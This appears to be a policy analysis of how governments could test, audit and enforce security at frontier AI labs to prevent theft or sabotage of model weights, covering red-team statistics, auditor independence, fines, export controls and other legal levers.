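The result depends on how likely the attacker was thought to be able to get in before the test, and on how likely the test team is to find a route if one exists. Someone who thinks a leading intelligence service could get into nine labs out of ten should still put the chance at 78 percent after one clean test. If the team is much weaker than the attacker and finds a route only 20 percent of the time, a clean test lowers an even chance only to 44 percent. A failed test is far more informative, because a team that reaches the weights has proved that a route exists.

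Repeated tests provide weaker evidence when they share blind spots. Suppose 15 of the 50 vulnerable labs have a kind of route that no team looks for, such as a component that a supplier has tampered with. The first test still finds routes at 30 labs, all among the other 35, and the second finds routes at 4 of the remaining 5. That leaves 16 vulnerable labs among the 66 with clean results, or 24 percent, compared with 14 percent if the tests were independent. More tests of the same sort could never push the figure below 23 percent, because the 15 labs would pass every time.

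A regulator should pick a second testing team that works differently from the first. For example, one team might start from outside the company and the other with an ordinary employee's account or a supplier's login. Sending the same team back the next year helps check repairs but gives much less new evidence about what that team missed the first time.

If two teams test the same lab independently, their results can also be used to estimate how many flaws both missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, which suggests that it finds about 60 percent of all flaws. Its 12 would then imply a total of about 20. The teams found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if the teams share blind spots, because it leaves out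 flaws that neither team is able to find.

### Too few qualified assessors

The number of people needed depends mostly on the tiers. Suppose there are five Tier 1 developers, and a team of ten spends eight months testing each one every year. A team can do only one such test a year, so the government needs 50 testers. Suppose also that Tier 2 contains 100 companies, and each yearly audit takes four people six weeks. Those audits require 2,400 person-weeks, or about 53 full-time auditors working 45 weeks a year.

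The 53 auditors would be easier to find, because many security firms already do similar work checking companies against fixed lists of controls. Raising the bottom of Tier 2 from 10^23 to, say, 10^25 FLOP would also reduce the number of auditors needed, but it could miss an efficient developer with something worth stealing. The main difficulty would be finding the 50 testers, who need the skill to imitate a state attacker and the clearances to read intelligence about it. Both the NSA and the labs want these people, the NSA for its own operations and the labs for defence.

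The NSA and CISA already have teams that test defence contractors free of charge. But without new staff, testing AI labs would take time away from their work on weapons makers and federal networks. Competition for assessors of all kinds is also likely to grow, since state and federal lawmakers, the executive branch and the industry have all made proposals for independent assessment (Center for Democracy and Technology, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, 2026).

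Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several grades of certificate and specialist endorsements. Less experienced auditors could then check login rules and visitor logs, while specialists check the servers that hold the model weights. Organisations could also form joint teams when no single one has all the skills needed. But accreditation would take time to set up, and a careless programme would certify weak auditors.

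Federally funded research centres could supply some of the specialists. The Federation of American Scientists, which suggested using them to assess the NSA's hacking benchmark, accepts that an extra assessor adds time and expense. Security testing would probably take longer and cost more than benchmark reviews, since the centres would have to send people to each lab for months.

### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

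Developers are already choosing their own auditors. Under the September accord with the White House, an outside auditor is to assess whether each company's internal controls are working (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In December the six signatories agreed to hire one by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledge sets no date for finishing an audit.

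Each company must hire its auditor by 31 December but has until 31 January to put in place minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls. An auditor could therefore start work before the company has decided what the audit should measure. This may help if the auditor can criticise the standards in draft. But the company writes the standards and picks the auditor, and an auditor who objects too much may not be rehired the next year.

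Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to work under standard terms, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for new ways of paying auditors. For example, developers could pay into a common fund, and the regulator could assign an auditor to each of them. Developers would then lose control over which outsiders saw their secrets, and the regulator would need enough expertise to choose auditors well.

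They also propose a waiting period before anyone moves between a lab and an auditor. This would reduce the temptation to go easy on a future employer but worsen the shortage of qualified people. If only 60 people were qualified and ten of them changed sides each year, a two-year wait would keep about 20 of them, a third of the total, out of their new jobs at any one time.

Some proposals add a body to oversee the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need final government approval. It would have to hire from the same small group of experts as the auditors it oversees.

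Government inspectors can also lose their independence, even if companies don't pay them. Mitch and colleagues found that auditors in many regimes also advise companies on how to interpret the rules and close gaps. This makes sense for a new field, but an inspector who recommended a design may be reluctant to fail it a year later. Using different people to advise and to judge would solve this, but it would again require more staff.

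### Systems that change between audits

An audit describes a lab on the days the auditors were there. Brundage and colleagues warn that its conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change the model and the software around it. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Early results from a long test can go out of date before the test ends. By the end of eight months, Tarn may have replaced the servers that the team attacked in the first week.

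Brundage and colleagues' remedy is to attach conditions to each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For example, an auditor might conclude that nobody can copy Tarn's weights without two approvals, provided that the weights stay in two named buildings. If Tarn opens a third, the finding lapses until someone checks again. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as management and safety culture at set intervals, review major events such as a new release or a serious incident as they happened, and use software to monitor fast-changing settings continuously.

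Someone has to decide which changes count as major. If the list of major changes is long, Tarn will spend much of its time waiting for reviews. If it is short, a series of small changes could undo a protection without triggering a review. An auditor who works inside the company would notice more of these small changes. The Assure Act, a California bill, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to model development, as Washenko (2026) reported in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*.

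Automatic monitoring also conflicts with the strictest security measures. A program that reports Tarn's settings to the regulator in real time needs a connection out of the protected network, and SL4 and SL5 try to limit such connections. Tarn could keep the monitor inside the network and send out only a short daily message confirming that each setting still matches the approved one. This would use very little bandwidth, but the regulator would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the monitor.

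### Inspectors as targets

An inspection report on a frontier lab lists security weaknesses, including some the lab has not yet fixed. If a regulator stored every lab's reports in one place, foreign intelligence services would have a reason to attack the regulator instead of the labs, and they might succeed. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel agency.

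Brundage and colleagues recommend sharing the most sensitive material with only a few members of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could analyse or summarise information too sensitive to share directly with the auditors. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases the regulator would see the full version.

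These precautions make the audit less thorough. Two people reading documents in a guarded room will find less than ten people with copies on their desks, and colleagues who can't see the evidence can't easily catch their mistakes. An AI summary might leave out an important detail, especially if the lab supplied the model that wrote it. The regulator could also destroy its copies once the lab had repaired the faults, but nobody could later check whether the inspector had missed something obvious.

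Inspectors need vetting too, because a spy might find it easier to become an auditor than to get a job on the team that handles a lab's model weights. The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues allows only people with the highest of five internal clearances to enter the most protected areas unescorted, and nobody may work there alone. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for this or whether the government has to help.

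If that rule applies to inspectors, either the lab or the government has to clear them. A lab that grants clearance could keep out an inspector it finds too demanding, but if the government grants it, the lab has to admit someone it has not checked itself. Escorting every inspector would make clearance unnecessary, but the escort would see where the inspector was heading and could warn colleagues, which would spoil an unannounced search for a fifth copy of the weights.

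## Penalties, incentives and the obstacles to enforcement

If an inspector found a forgotten copy of Tarn's weights, the regulator would need a way to make the company secure it. US officials already have several ways to pressure a developer, but Congress designed none of them for a lab with weak security. Some are too mild to change a large company's behaviour, and others do so much damage that officials will hesitate to use them.

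| Lever | Legal authority in the United States | Can a president use it alone? | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | State laws, but no federal law on lab security | No | Offences may go unnoticed |
| Orders to suspend work | No statute on weak lab security | Only indirectly, through export controls | Harm customers and research |
| Licences | None for AI developers | No | Need enough inspectors before work can start |
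| Federal contract conditions | Procurement law | Yes | Companies can turn down the work |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Yes | Cover transfers to foreigners, not storage at home |
| Defense Production Act | The 1950 act, which Congress must keep renewing | Yes | Doubtful basis for security standards |
| Civil liability | Mostly state law | No | Victims can rarely trace harm to a theft |
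| Benefits such as intelligence, land or power | Various | Mostly | Hard to take back |

### Graduated penalties

Under SAFE-AI, Mitch and colleagues suggest giving Tarn perhaps 90 days to fix a moderate fault and 30 days for a critical one, with monthly progress reports. Tarn would pay a fine only if it failed to make the repairs.

These fines look small compared with a large lab's revenue. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in its November 2026 securities filing, or about $185 million a day. The last column of the table shows RAND's illustrative fines in terms of Anthropic's sales.

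| Violation | Example | Fine | Equivalent in Anthropic's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Late incident report | $100,000 to $500,000 | Under 4 minutes |
| Significant | Repeated failure to apply core controls | $500,000 to $10 million | 4 to 78 minutes |
| Critical | Wilful negligence | From $10 million, plus, for instance, $5 million a day | 78 minutes, plus 39 minutes a day |

Mitch and colleagues would cap a lab's total fines at a fixed share of its annual revenue, such as 2 percent. For Anthropic, that would be about $1.4 billion at its third-quarter revenue rate, and daily fines for a critical violation would take about nine months to reach that cap. The cap is meant to protect small labs, but a lab with billions from investors and no revenue would have a cap of zero. The EU avoids this by setting its maximum fine at a share of turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is higher.

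Thirty days is also a long time to leave a critical fault unfixed, since an attacker might copy the weights in the first week. The regulator would need the power to order an immediate temporary fix, such as disconnecting the server.

SAFE-AI's regulator could also name offenders in a yearly blacklist. The US health department keeps a similar online list, nicknamed the "wall of shame", of health-record breaches affecting more than 500 people. Patients may leave a hospital that loses their records, but a lab's customers have less reason to leave because they lose little when someone copies its model.

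### How large a fine has to be

A fine deters a company if the amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company saves by breaking the rule. The earlier hypothetical security programme costs $300 million but is worth only $200 million to the company. A company that considers only its finances will skip the programme unless the expected fines exceed $100 million.

The next table compares the maximum fines in California and the EU, as applied to Anthropic. California's maximum for a violation is $1 million, about eight minutes of the company's sales. The EU's is roughly 3 percent of annualised turnover, or $2.04 billion.

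| Chance that the regulator finds the programme missing | Expected cost of a $1 million fine | Expected cost of a $2.04 billion fine | Fine needed to make the programme worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $20 million | $10 billion |
| 5% | $50,000 | $102 million | $2 billion |
| 25% | $250,000 | $510 million | $400 million |

The smaller fine would not deter the company even if the regulator were certain to find the violation. The larger one would deter it only if the chance of detection were about 5 percent or more. Companies may also expect to negotiate a fine down. If this company expected to pay a tenth of the maximum, it would skip the programme unless it thought the chance of being caught was at least 49 percent.

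Fines may have to provide more of the incentive to protect against sabotage. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, points out that a backdoor planted for use in wartime would not affect a company's profits in peacetime. If a $300 million programme against sabotage were worth nothing to the company, the expected fine would have to cover the programme's whole cost. With a $2.04 billion fine, that would require about a 15 percent chance of detection.

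Fines work much less well if the law punishes only the theft. The programme in the example cuts the chance of a theft by ten percentage points. If every theft came to light, a $2.04 billion fine for each one would make the programme worth another $204 million to the company. If only one theft in four came to light, the fine would add just $51 million to the programme's value, and the company would again be better off without it. Such a law would also discourage companies from looking for intruders, because finding one could cost them $2 billion.

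The best way to deal with undetected theft is to punish missing safeguards, because an inspector can find a badly guarded server whether or not anyone has stolen from it. The law could also punish hiding a theft more heavily than suffering one, so that a company that discovered an intruder would be better off reporting it.

Rewards for whistleblowers would further raise the chance of detecting violations. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group focused on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a federal whistleblower programme for the AI industry that would cover negligent practices. The Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. At that rate, an engineer whose information brought in $2 billion in penalties would receive at least $200 million. A much smaller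 reward would probably be enough to encourage reporting, and would give staff less reason to invent or exaggerate complaints.

### Suspensions and licences

An order to stop work can cost a large lab far more than most fines. Two of Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days in June 2026 after the Commerce Department's export-control letter. If a suspension of that length cut the company's sales by a fifth, it would lose about $670 million.

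Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Anthropic received the letter within about a day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and said the technique had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but no trusted body was responsible for checking either side's account. Rasser wants Congress to create one, with emergency powers and remedies in proportion to the problem.

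Proportionate remedies should be easier to design for weak security than for a flaw in a model's safeguards. A regulator could order a lab to delete surplus copies of its weights, or to keep a new model off its ordinary network, while customers kept using the models already on sale. SAFE-AI's regulator could halt training or deployment, but only for repeated or severe violations.

Under a licensing system, a company has to prove that it is secure before it starts. This is well suited to preventing theft, because the government does not have to wait for a failure that it might never notice. Congress requires licences for nuclear reactors but not for AI models. The shortage of assessors would also do more damage under licensing, because every delayed assessment would hold up research. Once a lab had a licence and hundreds of millions of customers, officials might find it almost unthinkable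 to revoke the licence.

### Conditions on federal contracts

A president can attach security terms to federal purchases without a new law. In the second RAND option, the White House budget office would set the policy and the council that writes federal purchasing rules would turn it into a contract clause. More sensitive data would require stronger protection. Mitch and colleagues suggest SL1 to SL3 for personnel records, SL4 for law enforcement data and SL5 for classified intelligence. A lab that failed to maintain its defences could lose its authorisation, and therefore its right to sell to agencies.

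The top tier, SL5, would be impossible to enforce today because nobody has built a system that meets it. A strict rule would leave intelligence agencies with no model to buy. The clause would also have to cover the systems where companies develop their models. Agencies already use models from OpenAI and Anthropic through approved cloud services, which lets the companies avoid applying the full set of controls to those development systems.

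A lab will accept such terms only if federal work is worth more to it than the security measures cost. If the required programme costs $300 million a year, a lab that earns $1 billion a year in profit from government work will probably pay for it, but one that earns $100 million may give up the work.

Officials can also weaken the threat of losing government contracts as a security incentive by using it for other purposes. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, then announced that companies using those models could no longer do business with the Pentagon. A lab that expects to lose its contracts in a political dispute has less reason to spend heavily on the security required to keep them.

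### The export rule of January 2025

The US government came closest to a binding security rule for model weights in the last week of the Biden administration. On 13 January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most US export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Much of the rule dealt with advanced chips, but it also introduced the first US export control on the weights of advanced closed models.

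The control covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Companies needed authorisation to send these weights to many countries. Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best published one.

Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception instead of applying for a licence if they met security conditions. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* says the exporter first had to ensure that the weights would be stored in a facility with data security protections, cybersecurity measures designed for AI, and checks on staff. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists FedRAMP High,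 the strictest level of the federal cloud scheme, among the framework's requirements.

The rule would have required an American lab to secure the building if it ran its best model in Norway, but would have let it keep the same weights on an ordinary server in California. Export law controls what leaves the country or reaches a foreigner, so it couldn't set a general standard for storage in the United States.

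Companies never had to comply with the rule's security conditions. The rule gave them until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of its terms, and a year from publication for the security conditions. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

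The withdrawal of these requirements is weak evidence that they were unworkable, because the main dispute was over limits on chip sales to other countries. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* urged the new administration to work with companies on similar requirements for models they store or train abroad. The Commerce Department could issue such a rule again without congressional approval.

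### The export order of June 2026

A year after dropping its control on weights, Commerce sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known use of US export-control powers of its kind.

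The letter's legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but applied to all foreign nationals. The larger problem is that using a model may not count as exporting it. The "deemed export" rule applies when a company releases technology or source code to a foreign national. Someone who types a question into a model gets only an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers.

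Commerce's own rules count against the possible reply that a foreign competitor could distil the model from enough of its answers. The rules say that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, and they exclude finished software from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, made a similar argument in a lawsuit on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

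The government would have a stronger case for controlling access to the weights themselves, since giving a foreign national direct access to them probably is a release. Commerce could require a licence for that, but a lab could comply by keeping foreign staff away from the weights while leaving its servers badly defended. A licence requirement would not stop a foreign spy from breaking in, and a lab whose weights are stolen has not exported anything in the ordinary sense.

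### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work, pay for new production capacity, and demand information from industry. President Biden used the last of these powers in an October 2023 executive order, which required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government how they protected the weights. Critics objected that this stretched a law meant for wartime production, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

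The act gives a president no clear power to set security standards for a private lab's own research. Someone who wilfully ignores a demand for information risks a year in prison, but the maximum fine is $10,000, less than Anthropic makes in sales in five seconds. The act may be more useful for supply, because a president could use it to finance protected chips or the sealed device that RAND proposed for weights, and to give the labs' orders for them priority.

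### Civil liability

People harmed by a stolen model could in theory sue the lab that failed to protect it. They would have to show that the attacker used that model, that the lab had been careless, and that better security would have prevented the harm. A victim of a cyberattack will rarely know which model the attacker used. If a foreign army gains from stolen research, there may be no identifiable victim who could sue.

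Shareholders have an easier case if a listed company exaggerates its security and its shares fall after a theft. But their losses are the company's losses, which it already had reason to avoid, so investor lawsuits add little incentive to prevent harm to everyone else.

Congress could make liability a stronger incentive for security by offering legal protection to labs that pass an independent security test. Ohio has had a similar law since 2018, which gives companies a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if they follow a recognised cybersecurity standard. A federal law would have to exclude labs that concealed faults, and its value would depend on how much labs feared being sued.

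### Benefits in exchange for security

The government can bargain with labs because they want several things from it. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* points out that AI companies have asked the US government for help against industrial espionage. The Cipher Brief suggests that the president designate AI and advanced computing as a critical infrastructure sector, with one agency responsible for helping companies defend themselves. The Energy Department already runs a programme that shares information on cyber threats with electricity companies.

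Threat intelligence is a poor reward for good security, however, because the lab with the weakest defences most needs a warning, and withholding it would help the attacker. Agencies should warn every lab that is in danger and attach security conditions only to commercial benefits.

Land and electricity suit this purpose better. A January 2025 executive order made federal sites available for AI data centres, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. Trump replaced that order in July 2025 but still offers federal land. The Future of Life Institute wants to limit privileged grid access to companies that can show they are protected against foreign theft.

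A federal lease could require security inspections for as long as the data centre operates. Electricity supply is harder to use for enforcement, because utilities, state regulators and regional grid operators control most connections. The government also loses much of its influence after construction. Cutting power to a working data centre would be as drastic as any suspension and would hurt every other company renting computers there.

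### What a president can do without Congress

In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published by Just Security on 30 November 2026, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue that the federal government must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to each company as a business decision.

A president who agrees can do some of this alone under existing law, by adding security clauses to federal contracts, reviving the export control on weights, putting conditions on the use of federal land, and directing the intelligence agencies to warn labs. He can also use the Defense Production Act while it remains in force. These powers would reach most large labs in some way, because each lab wants at least one of the federal benefits or sends something abroad.

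Only Congress can set a security standard for every frontier developer, fine those who fail it or require licences. It would also have to fund the inspectors. Rep. Ted Lieu's office complained in *AI models are escaping their cages* (2026) that the federal bills on AI and national security had not yet produced real accountability.

Presidential action is faster, but the next president can undo it just as fast, as happened with Biden's order and his export rule. A lab that needs three years to build a secure facility will hesitate to start if it expects the requirement to disappear in two. Using these powers gradually also risks overreach, because steps that are each lawful could add up to more than Congress would have approved. *Soft Nationalization* expects the US government to gain control of the labs through one measure after another as national security concerns grow, without taking ownership.

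### Dependence on the companies

A government that relies on a lab's models for defence may be reluctant to punish that lab. Governments also depend on the labs for knowledge. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, found that a handful of companies held most of the technical expertise in advanced AI. It predicted that voluntary information-sharing would be insufficient as the labs had more to lose from openness.

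The events of 2026 suggest that the government will act against a developer even when it depends on that developer. It cut Anthropic off from Pentagon business in March and forced two of the company's models offline in June. Neither action was about protecting model weights, though, and officials may be less willing to confront a developer over a security weakness that has not yet caused visible harm.

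The government can reduce its dependence on any one lab by buying from several, so that it can suspend one supplier without losing the service. Egan and colleagues also want officials to start drafting plans now for compulsory information-sharing and testing, in case the voluntary arrangements fail. Having these plans ready would make it harder for labs to put the government off with another promise.

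### Suspensions and the national lead

Stopping an American lab's work to protect America's lead in AI can shrink that lead. After the Hugging Face attack, Trump said that his administration was considering controls on AI but that the country also had to stay ahead of China (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*).

Some estimates put the lead at 90 days. If a suspension stopped all the leading lab's research for 30 days, and a theft would wipe out the lead, the suspension would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of theft by more than 33 percentage points, and few security faults are that serious. The case for suspension is stronger if the stolen model could also help someone build a weapon, because the harm would then go well beyond a lost lead.

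Officials should choose penalties that let research continue, such as a fine or an order to move the model weights to a safer network within a week. They should keep the power to halt work for when an intruder is already inside the lab's systems or the lab refuses to fix its security.

### Moving abroad

A lab that dislikes American rules could train its next model in another country. OpenAI already plans large data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and smaller ones in Norway and Britain, as part of its Stargate programme.

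Moving a whole frontier lab would still be difficult. Egan and colleagues report that the United States has 74.4 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that private companies own almost 94 percent of that share. A lab that left would need to find chips, electricity and staff elsewhere, and it could need a licence to send its existing weights abroad if Commerce restored the 2025 control.

That rule also covered certain weights that companies produced abroad using advanced chips made with American technology, which include most of the chips a frontier lab would want. BIS warned cloud providers that they might be aiding a violation if they helped companies based outside a list of approved countries train a covered model. These provisions would make moving abroad a poor way to avoid the rule, though BIS would struggle to inspect a data centre in a country that did not cooperate.

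### Rivals under looser rules

Even if every American lab follows the same security rules, a foreign competitor may face none. It can spend on chips what American labs spend on security, and let its researchers share ideas freely. Rasser proposes that allied countries recognise each other's security reviews, which would spare labs from going through several. Allies could also agree on a common minimum standard, so that none attracted labs with weaker requirements.

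China is unlikely to join such an agreement. The best reply to concerns about Chinese competition is that American labs have more to lose from theft while they are ahead, and that a competitor able to steal their work gains more from their weak security than it saves by neglecting its own. This answers the objection that security is expensive better than the objection that it slows research, because strict limits on what each researcher can see might slow American labs enough for China to overtake them without stealing anything.

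### The burden on small entrants

A $300 million security programme would cost Anthropic less than half a percent of its annualised revenue. A new lab that had raised $3 billion from investors and had no sales yet would spend a tenth of its money on the same programme.

The best response is to lower the cost of meeting the standard. The US government has offered free advice and training to small defence contractors whose security duties it could not reduce. If it gave small labs space in a shared secure facility, it could later recover some of the cost from those that succeeded, for example by taking a small share of their revenue until they had repaid the subsidy.
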